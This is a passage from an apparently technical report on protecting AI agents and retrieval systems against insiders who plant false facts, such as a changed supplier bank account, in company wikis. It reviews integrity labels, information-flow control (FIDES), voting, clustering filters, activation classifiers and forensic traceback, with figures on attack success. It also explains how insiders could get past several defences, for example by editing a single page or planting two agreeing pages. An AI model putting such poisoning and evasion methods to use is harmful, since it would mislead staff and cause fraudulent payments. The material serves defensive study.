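The simplest measure is to let fewer people edit. If a company of 2,000 lets only the eight people in accounts edit the supplier page, the marketing contractor can no longer change the printing firm's bank details, and neither can an intruder using the contractor's account, though any of the eight still can. The restriction also has to cover everything the agent searches, because the contractor could otherwise create a new page about the same supplier. Restricted pages go out of date, because a buyer who notices a wrong phone number has to ask accounts to correct it and may not bother.

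A company can also give each page a named owner and have the wiki notify them of every change. An owner who knows the supplier would probably notice a new account number, so this works against honest mistakes and a colleague acting alone. It doesn't help if the owner plants the false number or colludes with the person who does. Owners also need time to read the notifications, and the company has to replace any owner who leaves.

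If a second person must approve each page before it enters the agents' index, no insider can change the index alone, including the page owner, as long as owners can't approve their own edits. An intruder would need two accounts. Staff could still read the new version at once while agents kept using the last approved one. Two colleagues can defeat this control by colluding, and ten people who may approve each other's edits form 45 possible pairs. An approver who can't check the account number may also approve a false one. At three minutes each, reviewing 400 edits a day would take 20 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. Software teams accept a similar burden for code because a bad change can break the product, but few departments review their wiki that way.

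That burden is a reason to approve only a small, curated set of pages and have agents answer high-stakes questions from those alone. People who can edit only other pages then can't influence these answers. The owners of the curated pages still can, but if those pages also need approval, it takes two owners to plant a false fact. Agents will fail to answer some questions that the wider wiki could have answered. Somebody also has to recognize high-stakes questions in advance, which is hard because a request like "pay this month's invoices" depends on bank details without mentioning them.

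Agents also need their own permissions. Separate agent accounts, read-only by default, would replace the kind of shared database session that let attackers in during the *Oracle Poisoning* study. An agent that has to write could get access to a single folder. An agent should also never be able to do more than its current user may, or its account becomes another confused deputy. Separate accounts don't stop page owners from writing harmful text under their own names, or colleagues from persuading an agent to save a false note where it is allowed to write. Administrators also have to set up, review and close all these accounts.

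These controls determine who can write a page, but an agent treats all the pages it can read the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends supplementing such permissions with labels that let software track where the text in an agent's context came from.

### Biba's integrity model

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described how to do this for military computers. In his scheme, every file and running program has an integrity level. A file's level depends on how much damage an unauthorized change could do, and a program's level depends on how far the organization trusts the person using it.

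Biba set out several versions. In the strict one, a program may not read anything below its own level or change anything above it, so unreliable data can't reach an important file even through a chain of other programs. The "low-water mark" version lets a program read anything, but the program's level then drops to that of the least reliable file it has read, and it can no longer change anything above that level. A looser version checks only what a program changes, regardless of what it has read. Most office agents today work like the looser version, since the software checks whether the clerk may send payments but ignores what the agent read beforehand.

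*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agents: once the model has read untrusted data, it may not authorize a high-integrity action. Let $C$ be the context, $I(x)$ the integrity level of an item in it, and $r(a)$ the level that action $a$ requires. Then

$$I(C) = \min_{x \in C} I(x), \qquad a \text{ is allowed} \iff I(C) \ge r(a)$$

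Suppose a company uses three levels. Level 1 is a wiki page that any employee can edit. Level 2 is a page with an owner and a second person's approval. Level 3 is the finance system, where only finance staff can change a supplier's bank details, after confirming the new details with the supplier. The clerk's request and the developer's instructions also count as level 3. Sending a payment requires level 3, drafting one for a person to check requires level 2, and answering a question requires level 1.

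| Source of the bank details in the context | Level of the context | Send the payment | Draft the payment | Answer a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance system only | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finance system and an approved page | min(3, 2) = 2 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finance system and the open wiki page | min(3, 1) = 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

If the agent reads the vendor's bank details both on the wiki page and in the finance system, its context has level 1, and the software blocks the payment. It blocks the payment even when the two numbers match, because it doesn't check whether the wiki page is true. Reading the finance system again won't help, because the context's level is the lowest level of anything in it. The agent has to start again with a new context and read only the finance system, so the contractor's false number has no effect on the payment.

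The labels also have to carry over to what the agent writes, or an agent could turn a level 1 page into a level 3 memo. In *Kairos* (2026), anywhere an agent writes takes on the merged labels of everything the agent had read. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to summaries, so a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity.

A clerk can still undo this protection by copying the contractor's number from the wiki into the finance system, where it becomes a level 3 record. This is why the confirmation with the supplier matters. The rule also doesn't stop dishonest finance staff, because their text has the highest level by definition.

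### An agent that enforces labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an agent program called FIDES that enforces such a rule. Each tool returns its results with labels, the program keeps a running label for the conversation, and a separate policy check allows or blocks each tool call. The check doesn't rely on the model's judgment, so a planted instruction can't get an exception by persuading the model.

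An integrity label can simply be "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list everyone able to write an item. Combining two items then combines their lists:

$$W(x) \cup W(y)$$

This is the same set *W* used to measure how many people can influence an assistant's answer. A payment rule could require that everyone in *W* work in finance. One open wiki page would add all 2,000 employees to *W*, so the payment would fail the check.

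FIDES tries to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model. When a search returns an untrusted page, the program stores the page in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a tool attach the page to a message without reading it. To get information from the page, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. Rules can treat the parts of an action differently, for example by accepting untrusted text in the body of a message but never as the recipient. A rule for payments could require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted reference line.

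Costa and colleagues also propose letting the main model see an untrusted answer if it is only a yes or no, since one bit can hardly carry a planted instruction. An insider could still plant a false answer. If the agent asks whether a supplier has passed its security review, a false yes is enough to mislead it. The tests did not include this option.

The researchers ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. They compared FIDES with a basic agent, with label checks on and off. The task completion figures in the table are from runs without an attack.

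| Agent | Label checks | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack with either agent, so FIDES's additional mechanisms only recover some of the task completion lost to the checks. Averaged over the four settings, adding label checks to the basic agent cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Current models may do better still.

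The count of zero successful attacks depends on two choices the researchers made. They labelled as untrusted exactly those data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a company would have to guess which fields an attacker might use. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers discounted them after reading them. One reason they gave for discounting an attack was that it altered text without changing the agent's actions. An employee like Eve, who wanted the sales director to read false figures, would consider that a success.

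FIDES also treats its replies to the user as harmless by default, although a company could apply a policy to them too. *SPA* checks every item against a policy before showing it.

The larger gap for insider attacks is in the threat model. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, so the contractor's edit would count as trusted. The products make similar choices. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that GitHub's connector for agents labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. That protects a company from strangers, but any employee with commit permission to a private repository can add text that is labeled trusted. The mechanism would work just as well with labels based on who can write each item, if the company supplied them.

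Developers can already try this. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line agent also has an experimental version, which doesn't yet cover all tools.

### Keeping untrusted passages from the final writer

A system that only answers questions may make no payments that a defence could block. For this case, *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence in which the model that writes the answer never receives the retrieved documents.

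Cordon-MAS splits the work among four agents. An Extractor reads the documents and turns them into cards that each state one fact, with its source. An Auditor compares the cards and rejects suspicious ones. A Gate decides whether the remaining cards are enough to answer the question, and a Synthesizer writes the answer from those cards alone. For each claim $c$, the Auditor calculates a risk score

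$$R(c) = F(c)\,\big(1 - S(c)\big)$$

where $F(c)$ is how much the answer changes if the claim is removed, and $S(c)$ is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65.

The researchers planted one document per question and tested 50 questions from each of five public datasets. The attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS, 27.5% with no defence, and 14.3% against the best of the other defences tested. When no documents were planted, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of the questions. The answers it gave were right more often than the undefended system's, so it still got about 49% of all questions right, compared with 53% for the undefended system. It also cost 2.8 times as much to run.

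The 2.1% figure is uncertain. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time in the main test but 26.5% in a repeat with a different sample of 100 questions.

Most of the protection also seems to come from comparing sources. When Yu and colleagues removed only the Auditor, attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average, compared with 6% against the full system in the same test. The 41% is even higher than the undefended system's rate in the main test, though the two tests weren't identical. The result makes sense for planted facts, because turning a page into a card removes persuasive wording and instructions but can leave a false account number intact.

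This reliance on agreement works poorly for office facts. If the correct account number appears on only one page, $S$ is 0 and removing the claim changes the answer completely, so the Auditor would reject the correct number. If the contractor plants two pages with the same false number and one correct page remains, each planted claim agrees with one of the two others, so $S$ is 0.5, the risk can't exceed 0.5, and both planted claims pass. The correct number has no support, and the Auditor rejects it if its influence is above 0.65.

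Yu and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, in which several planted documents support each other, and 63.3% got through the whole system. They conclude that the system would need outside evidence, such as records of who wrote what. With such records, a system could count agreeing authors instead of agreeing documents. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) takes a similar approach for agent memory, raising a note's trust level only when at least two independent parties support it, such as people in different administrative domains. One contractor who wrote two pages would fail that test, but two colluding colleagues in different departments might pass it.

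### When every page is open to everyone

The main objection to integrity labels is that most office work depends on pages anyone can edit, so agents' labels fall as they read and the agents stop. If a fifth of a company's pages are at level 1, an agent that reads five pages at random has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of reading none of them. If three fifths are at level 1, the chance is 1%. Biba wrote that a program could sabotage its own work this way and could recover only by starting again.

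The basic agent's results support this, as its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20% once label checks were on. Many banking tasks also failed under FIDES because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Labels also spread further than they need to. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES's tracking method on 140 cases where untrusted data had no effect on the later action, and the method raised an alarm in 94.

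Rearranging agents can only partly limit the spread of restrictive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents in which some tools introduced a restrictive label. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them labelled, sending messages through a central coordinator restricted about 5 percentage points more calls than letting the agents contact each other directly. Confining the labelled tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it, and the researchers conclude that systems also need a controlled way to lift labels. Their simulation used labels for sensitive data, but labels for unreliable data merge in the same way.

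A low label restricts an agent only when an action requires a higher one. The basic agent lost no performance on AgentDojo's travel tasks because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after it had read untrusted text. In the three-level example, an agent at level 1 could still look things up and answer questions.

An agent can also leave the reading of open pages to a helper or a temporary copy of itself. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent send a helper to read untrusted data and return a labelled message. The main agent's own level doesn't change until it opens the message. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporary copy of the agent that can return only fields fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity rating. When the software blocks an action, it also lists the permitted ways to proceed.

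On a set of 20 simulated corporate tasks, agents using APPA completed 87–91% of runs, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. Removing the temporary copies cut one model's completion rate to 56.5%, and removing the suggested ways forward cut it to 35.0%, but still no attack succeeded. These results are the best evidence that blocked agents can recover, though they come from the system's own designers. The designers also report that FIDES did much worse on the same tasks, but the policies they gave it omitted several rules the tasks depended on. A temporary copy that has read a false page can still return a false value in the right format, as Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge, so a company should keep treating that value as untrusted.

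More precise tracking would lower fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and let none of 34 attack calls through. But it missed some real influence in 3.9% of runs, so a company that uses it relies on a good estimate instead of a firm rule.

The remaining option is to ask a person. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the user can vouch for a piece of untrusted data or approve a single action. The agent is also given its label and the rules, so it can avoid reading untrusted text it doesn't need. That would have helped in one of FIDES's failures, where the agent lowered its label by listing all the Slack channels even though the user had already named the right one. Microsoft warns that approvals scale poorly and make people less vigilant.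 Approvals also help against a planted fact only if the approver checks a source other than the planted page, so the request should show where the account number came from and who could have changed it.

The objection is weakest for the actions that could do the most damage. Payments, salaries and access rights usually have an official system, and a label rule only forces the agent to use it. The objection is much stronger for work where the wiki is the only record, such as following a team's instructions for restarting a server. In those cases, the company has to raise the page to level 2 by giving it an owner and an approver, have a person confirm the action, or accept the risk.

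### Research and official guidance

Researchers have done little work on protecting the store itself. In their survey, Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks on the store and only 4 defences of it, compared with 12 defences that work during retrieval and 21 that work after it. Two of the four store defences, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, record where stored evidence came from. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps only after the damage is done. The survey covers studies of RAG, so its count understates the defences available. Companies can also use the permissions and approval steps that ordinary document systems already have. However, the survey shows that few researchers have measured how well such controls work when the reader is an agent.

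Official guidance recommends several of the measures above, although it rarely addresses employees' wiki edits. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for language models, but the 2025 edition's entry on vector stores is more relevant here. It lists insiders as a possible source of poisoned data and recommends detailed access controls, regular audits of the store, and accepting data only from verified sources.

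Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, also calls for giving users and programs only the access they need and for dividing sensitive duties between people. It includes approval by two people as an option for important changes. NIST wrote the catalogue before office agents existed and proposed adaptations for AI systems, including agents, in August 2025.

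CISA's revised insider guide does not cover the AI agents that organizations run, but its *AI Data Security*, published with the National Security Agency and other partners in May 2025, applies to data that AI systems use in operation as well as in training. It advises organizations to track where data came from and to authenticate trusted revisions with digital signatures. Signatures would expose someone who altered a record outside the approved process, but not a page owner who signed a false account number.

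## Checking retrieved text before the agent uses it

Permissions and signatures can't keep out every false page, so other defences examine passages after the retriever selects them. Some remove suspicious passages, some flag suspicious answers, and some have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the results. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against outsiders who add several similar texts to a collection of public facts, whereas an insider may need to add only one page or change one number.

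### Filters that look for similar passages

The attacker in PoisonedRAG had a language model write five texts supporting the same false answer, and such texts resemble each other. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among genuine ones on MS-MARCO.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance in a two-stage defence. It first sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. It removes a group if its passages are unusually close and also share many words in the same order. The word comparison is meant to save genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

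In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and selects which source to answer from. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives results for RobustRAG, a voting method explained below.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages | RobustRAG |
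|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one document) | 73% | 50% | 9% | 27% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% | 46% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% | 75% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

The first stage works well when there are several planted documents to group together, but a single document has nothing to be grouped with. Against one document, most of the protection comes from the second stage, which relies on the model's own knowledge. The model had relevant knowledge because the questions were about public facts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of them correctly without any documents. The printing supplier's account number was not in its training data, so the second stage could do little to protect the accounts clerk.

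Zhou and colleagues also tested planted documents that varied in style and reasoning, using another model, Mistral Nemo 12B. Attacks still succeeded only 1–9% of the time with both stages in place, but these questions were also about public facts.

Kim and colleagues built RAGDefender, a filter that needs no extra model calls. For simple questions, it sorts the passages into two groups and picks the five most important words. If most passages contain at least three of these words, it treats the larger group as planted; otherwise, it treats the smaller group as planted. It uses the size of that group to estimate how many passages were planted, *N*. It then ranks the passages by how often they appear in the most similar pairs and removes the top *N*.

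RAGDefender cut the attack success rate from 89% to 2% in a test using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every genuine one. Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter. When these attackers made their passages less alike, the filter still cut their success rate on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%. Attacks using synonyms, paraphrases or a mixture of tricks succeeded 8–13% of the time. The filter did much worse with BlendedRAG, one of the three other RAG designs they tested, where it cut the success rate only from 90% to 62%.

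Company pages could confuse this filter. Suppose the assistant retrieves five pages about the printing supplier, and most of them contain its name and the words "bank" and "account". RAGDefender may then treat the larger group as planted. If it splits the pages into a group of four and a group of one, it would remove the four and keep the page least like the others, which could be the false one. This problem didn't appear in the tests on Natural Questions, where each question had one genuine passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so the genuine passages had little in common.

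*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, more cautious filter. It takes ten retrieved passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and removes at most one group of similar passages, which must contain at least three. If several groups qualify, it removes the one with the highest score for relevance to the question, size and closeness. With five planted passages per question and GPT-5 as the model, attacks succeeded 0–13% of the time across three datasets and three kinds of attack. However, the filter will always let through one or two false pages that resemble nothing else, and it might remove three genuine pages written from the same template.

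All these filters sometimes remove good passages. GuardRAG removed 0–10% of the genuine ones. TrustRAG's first stage, used alone when there was no attack, lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 71% to 65%. Without an attack, RAGDefender lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2% and had no measurable effect on the other models.

An insider can evade this whole approach by editing a true page. If a colleague changes one number in the supplier list, the passage's vector hardly changes and no new group appears. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also looks for planted documents with similar phrasing, so it would miss this edit too. Checking for unnatural wording doesn't help either, because the company wrote nearly all of the edited page. Even with outsiders' texts, Zhou and colleagues found that planted and genuine documents overlapped heavily in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

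### Classifiers and the model's internal activity

A trained classifier can judge each passage without comparing it with others. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, tested two classifiers that look for documents contradicting known facts. The classifiers caught 80–98% of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms in 2–11% of the clean ones. Training such a classifier requires the correct facts, so nobody could train one on the supplier's correct account number without already having a reliable record of it.

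RevPRAG examines the model instead of the passages. As a language model processes its context, each layer produces numbers called activations. RevPRAG collects the activations for the last token of the input, and a small neural network turns them into a vector. Tan and colleagues trained this network on labelled examples so that correct answers get vectors close to each other and far from those of poisoned answers. RevPRAG compares each new answer with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the one with the closest vector.

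The check caught 97% or more of the poisoned answers in nearly every test, with a false alarm rate between 0.1% and 7.5%. The results were almost as good when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the case where clustering fails. The check takes about two thousandths of a second.

False alarms would still outnumber real ones in most companies. If one answer in a thousand were poisoned, and a detector caught 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 1% of correct ones, about one alarm in eleven would be real. To run the detector, a company also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't give customers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the services could run the check themselves.

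It isn't clear what the activations reveal, but they may reflect a conflict between the planted answer and what the model learned in training, as when a text names Fuji as the world's highest mountain. The supplier's account number would create no such conflict, because the true and false numbers are equally unfamiliar to the model. Tan and colleagues didn't test the detector on private facts or against an attacker who knows about it.

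### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limits how much any one retrieved passage can affect the answer, without trying to identify the planted passage. It splits the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage each. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know. The software then combines the answers.

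For multiple-choice questions, the method counts votes. Free text is harder because two answers can mean the same thing but use different words. One version extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the keywords with enough support, without being given the passages. Another version builds the answer one token at a time by adding up the probabilities from the separate passages, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

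For the simple vote, suppose the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker can add at most *k′*. The added passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving *k* − *k′*. If $v_1$ of these vote for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the attacker can't change the result when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because the attacker has only *k′* votes to give to the runner-up. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It guarantees that the leading answer wins, not that it is true. Xiang and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can work unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones.

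In tests of RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted, attacks on short-answer questions succeeded 37–97% of the time without the defence and 3–15% with it, across two small open models. For these models, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack for 26–38% of the short-answer questions and about 70% of the multiple-choice ones. Without an attack, the defence changed accuracy little in most tests, though GPT-3.5 lost 9 percentage points on one dataset.

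Estimates of the delay from RobustRAG vary. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, partly because each model call processes only one passage. Zhou and colleagues found that it took 11 to 12 times as long, with 11 model calls instead of one. The difference may depend on whether the calls run at the same time. TrustRAG needed three calls and took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

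### A vote with five passages

Suppose the accounts clerk's assistant retrieves five passages, and each one that contains an account number for the printing supplier counts as one vote for that number.

| Retrieved passages | Votes for the correct number | Votes for the false number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine pages with the number, one planted page | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| Two genuine pages with the number, three planted pages | 2 | 3 | False |
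| One genuine page with the number, one planted page, three pages without a number | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The only page with the number, after an insider's edit, and four pages without a number | 0 | 1 | False |

In the first case, the genuine pages have four votes and the attacker has one, so the guarantee holds. It would also hold against two planted pages, since three genuine votes would remain. With three planted pages, only two genuine votes would remain and the false number would win.

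In the last case, the insider's edit leaves no correct number to count in the vote, because the other four pages don't mention the account. An insider can deliberately choose a fact that appears on only one page.

The keyword version of RobustRAG would have trouble here too. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least

$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\; 3)$$

answers, where *n* is the number of passages from which the model gave an answer. The threshold falls when *n* is small so that some keywords survive. With one answer, it is 0.2, and the edited number passes. With five answers, it is 1, so even a lone planted page would get its number through to the final step. The model would then see both numbers in an alphabetical list, with no sign that four pages supported one and a single page the other. Xiang and colleagues chose these settings for ten passages, where a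 keyword needs support from at least two answers if every passage produces one. A company that retrieves five would have to raise the threshold.

Xiang and colleagues also examined attackers who change existing passages. An added passage displaces the lowest-ranked one, but an editor can alter the passage that matters most. With Mistral 7B and one altered passage out of ten, the share of questions covered by the guarantee fell from 71% to 59% for multiple-choice questions and from 26–38% to 13–28% for short-answer questions. The passages came from Google searches on public questions, where several pages often contain the answer. The guarantee would probably cover fewer questions on a company wiki that records many facts only once.

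Voting can also reject honest changes. If the supplier moves to another bank and the accounts team updates the list, four old documents with the previous number will outvote the updated list. The software counts how often the company has written something down, which is a poor guide to whether it is still true. Cordon-MAS, which also rewards agreement between documents, has the same problem with a fact that appears on only one page.

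### A rule base organized by category

A filter can use more information when the store has a known structure. In July 2026, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues showed this in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. They simulated a military system in which a language model directs drones and ground robots according to 60 written rules, split evenly among workflow, when to use force, and what the machines can do. For each operator command, the system retrieves the three closest rules.

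The attacker adds a rule that mixes vocabulary from all three categories, so that it resembles almost any command. Without a defence, one such rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 commands.

The mixture also makes the rule detectable. Let $d(r,c)$ be the distance between the vector of rule *r* and that of the nearest genuine rule in category *c*. The researchers calculate

$$\text{spread}(r) = \max_c d(r,c) - \min_c d(r,c)$$

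A genuine rule is close to its own category and far from at least one other, so its spread is large. Distances of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.35, for example, give a spread of 0.25. A planted rule is about equally far from all three categories, so its spread is small. Distances of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.30 give a spread of 0.08. The software flags any rule with a spread below 0.17. A second detector learns a boundary around the vectors of the genuine rules and flags anything outside it. If either detector flags a rule, the software removes it and takes the next one from a list of ten candidates.

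The two detectors together caught all 24 planted rules and removed none of the 60 genuine ones. No planted rule reached the model, even when a quarter of the rule base was poisoned. The check added 7 milliseconds per command and needed no extra model calls.

Solanki and colleagues tested the filter on the same rules they used to build it. They placed the 0.17 threshold in the gap between the genuine and planted rules, and trained the second detector on the 60 genuine ones. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how often the filter would reject a new, legitimate rule. The attacker they considered could add rules but not edit existing ones, and the researchers leave attacks that stay within one category to future work.

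An insider who knows the categories could write a false rule that fits one of them, and changing a single word in a genuine rule might barely alter its spread. A company could still use the idea by flagging bank details that appear outside the finance section of its wiki. That would catch the marketing contractor's new page about the printing supplier, but not an edit to the supplier list.

### When a second source is independent

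The filters and votes compare retrieved passages with each other, with the model's memory or with patterns from earlier examples. The agent can also check a claim against a separate system. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave agents access to the actual code, two of three models stopped accepting the invented function altogether. Such a check can expose a single planted page or a changed digit, even if the text looks natural. It usually takes one extra lookup, but it works only for facts that another system also records.

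The second source has to be independent of the first. Two open wiki pages aren't, because one contractor can edit both. Even the finance system isn't independent if it imports bank details from the wiki every night, since anyone who can edit the wiki page can then change the finance record indirectly. Let $W^*(x)$ be everyone who can change source *x*, either directly or by changing something it copies from. No single person can falsify both *x* and *y* if

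$$W^*(x) \cap W^*(y) = \varnothing$$

that is, if nobody belongs to both groups.

Few companies meet this condition completely. An administrator can often change both systems, and some finance staff can probably edit the wiki too. Agreement between the two sources rules out a lie by the marketing contractor, who can change only one, but not by a finance clerk who can change both.

A company can deal with such overlaps by asking how many people would have to act together to put the same false number in both places. One person is enough if both are open wiki pages, or if one is a wiki page and the other is a finance record that the same clerk can edit. If a colleague must approve every change to the finance record, it takes two people, provided that nobody can approve their own change or bypass the approval.

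Older records can help even when the same person has access to both systems. The bank's statement of last month's payment to the supplier doesn't change when a clerk edits the wiki today. Comparing the two would show that the account number is new, but not whether the supplier asked for the change. Someone has to ask the supplier, using a phone number that didn't come from the suspect page, because whoever changed the account number could have changed the phone number too.

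In Solanki and colleagues' system, a second language model compares every rule in the context with a verified copy of the rule base and flags any rule that isn't in the copy. This could catch an altered rule that the category filter misses, as long as the attacker can't write to the copy and the software doesn't automatically update the copy from the live rule base. Someone then has to approve each legitimate change before it enters the copy, and a company willing to do that work could have its agents read the verified copy directly.

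## Auditing edits and tracing a bad answer to its source

An approver can miss a false account number, so even a verified copy of a document may contain one. When somebody notices a wrong answer, the company has to find the text that caused it, work out who changed that text, and warn everyone else who relied on it. How much of this the company can do depends on the records it was already keeping.

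### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What to keep | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | The account, time, old text and new text of every change, including deletions and notes in agent memory | Who changed the number, and what it was before |
| Retrieval | The user, the question, the answer, and every passage in the context with its version | What the agent read |
| Index | The index version behind each answer, and when each page version entered and left the index | Whether the agent could have read a given edit |
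| Actions | Every tool call with its inputs and result, the user it ran for, and any approval | What the agent did with the number |

Most wikis already keep an edit history. The other records have to come from the software that runs the agent and its search.

The retrieval record should include passages that the answer doesn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that uncited passages can shape an answer even when every document is authentic and every citation is genuine. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes cryptographic receipts that tie an answer to its cited evidence, which would help an auditor but would not cover uncited passages.

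The index version matters because an edit saved at 4:12 can't have caused an answer at 4:13 if the index didn't update until 4:20. A company that rents its search service normally has to trust the provider about which version the service used. *VERIF*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), offers a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check that the retrieved passages came from the promised index and snapshot without seeing the data behind that claim.

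An administrator who can edit both the wiki and the logs could remove the evidence of a false edit, so someone else should control the logs. A person should also review them, because the agents in the *Oracle Poisoning* study accepted an altered entry almost every time, even when they had its earlier version.

### From a missing payment to everyone affected

Suppose the printing supplier calls on March 19 to say its invoice is still unpaid. The action record shows that the accounts clerk's agent sent the money on March 5, to an account the supplier doesn't recognize. The retrieval record for that session lists five passages. Only one contains the account number, and it comes from version 58 of the supplier page.

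The page now shows the correct number because someone restored it on March 9. An investigator who looked only at the current wiki might conclude that the agent had made up the incorrect number it gave. The edit history shows that the marketing contractor's account created version 58 on March 3, and the index record shows that the agent could read that version eight minutes later.

This identifies the account that made the edit but doesn't establish who was responsible. Sign-in records may show that the edit came from an unfamiliar device, which would suggest a compromised account. Or the contractor may produce an email, apparently from the supplier, asking for the change. In that case the contractor was deceived, and investigators need to find out who sent the email.

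The investigator also has to work forward from the edit. Let $V$ be the set of document versions that contain the false number, and $R(a)$ the versions retrieved for answer $a$. The answers to check are

$$A(V) = \{a : R(a) \cap V \neq \varnothing\}$$

Suppose the search finds 14 answers, given to nine people. One of those people pasted the number into a budget memo, which agents later retrieved for three more answers. The investigator adds the memo to $V$, which brings the total to 17, and repeats the search until it finds no new documents. Agent logs don't record people copying text by hand, so the investigator also has to search the store for the number. Page-view records can identify people who read the false page without using an agent.

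Some of the 17 answers may be correct, because an agent could have retrieved the page to find the supplier's phone number. The company can correct the passage, ask the model each question again, and see whether the answer changes. It can repeat the test several times because a model's answers vary. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) uses a similar idea, with software that looks for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer on its own, so a person can check those sentences instead of reading the whole document.

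### Software that finds the responsible passage

A text search is enough to find an account number, but it may fall short if the answer is a conclusion based on several passages or if nobody kept a retrieval record. Two methods from largely the same research team start with only the question, the wrong answer a user reported, and access to the store.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the earlier method, RAGForensics. It works as follows:

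1. The retriever fetches the five passages closest to the question.
2. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it encourages the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
3. The software sets aside the passages the model blames and retrieves again from the rest.
4. It stops when it has five passages that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three public datasets, normally with five planted passages per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. A simpler approach, asking the model which passages it had used, missed 17–33% of the planted passages in the PoisonedRAG attacks.

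Removing the blamed passages stopped the false answer in at least 88% of cases, but the system then gave the right answer only 40–84% of the time, probably because the remaining passages didn't always contain the right answer. Adding a correct passage with a marker instructing the model to prefer it raised that to 96–100%. This repair requires someone who knows the correct answer and a marker that ordinary editors can't add.

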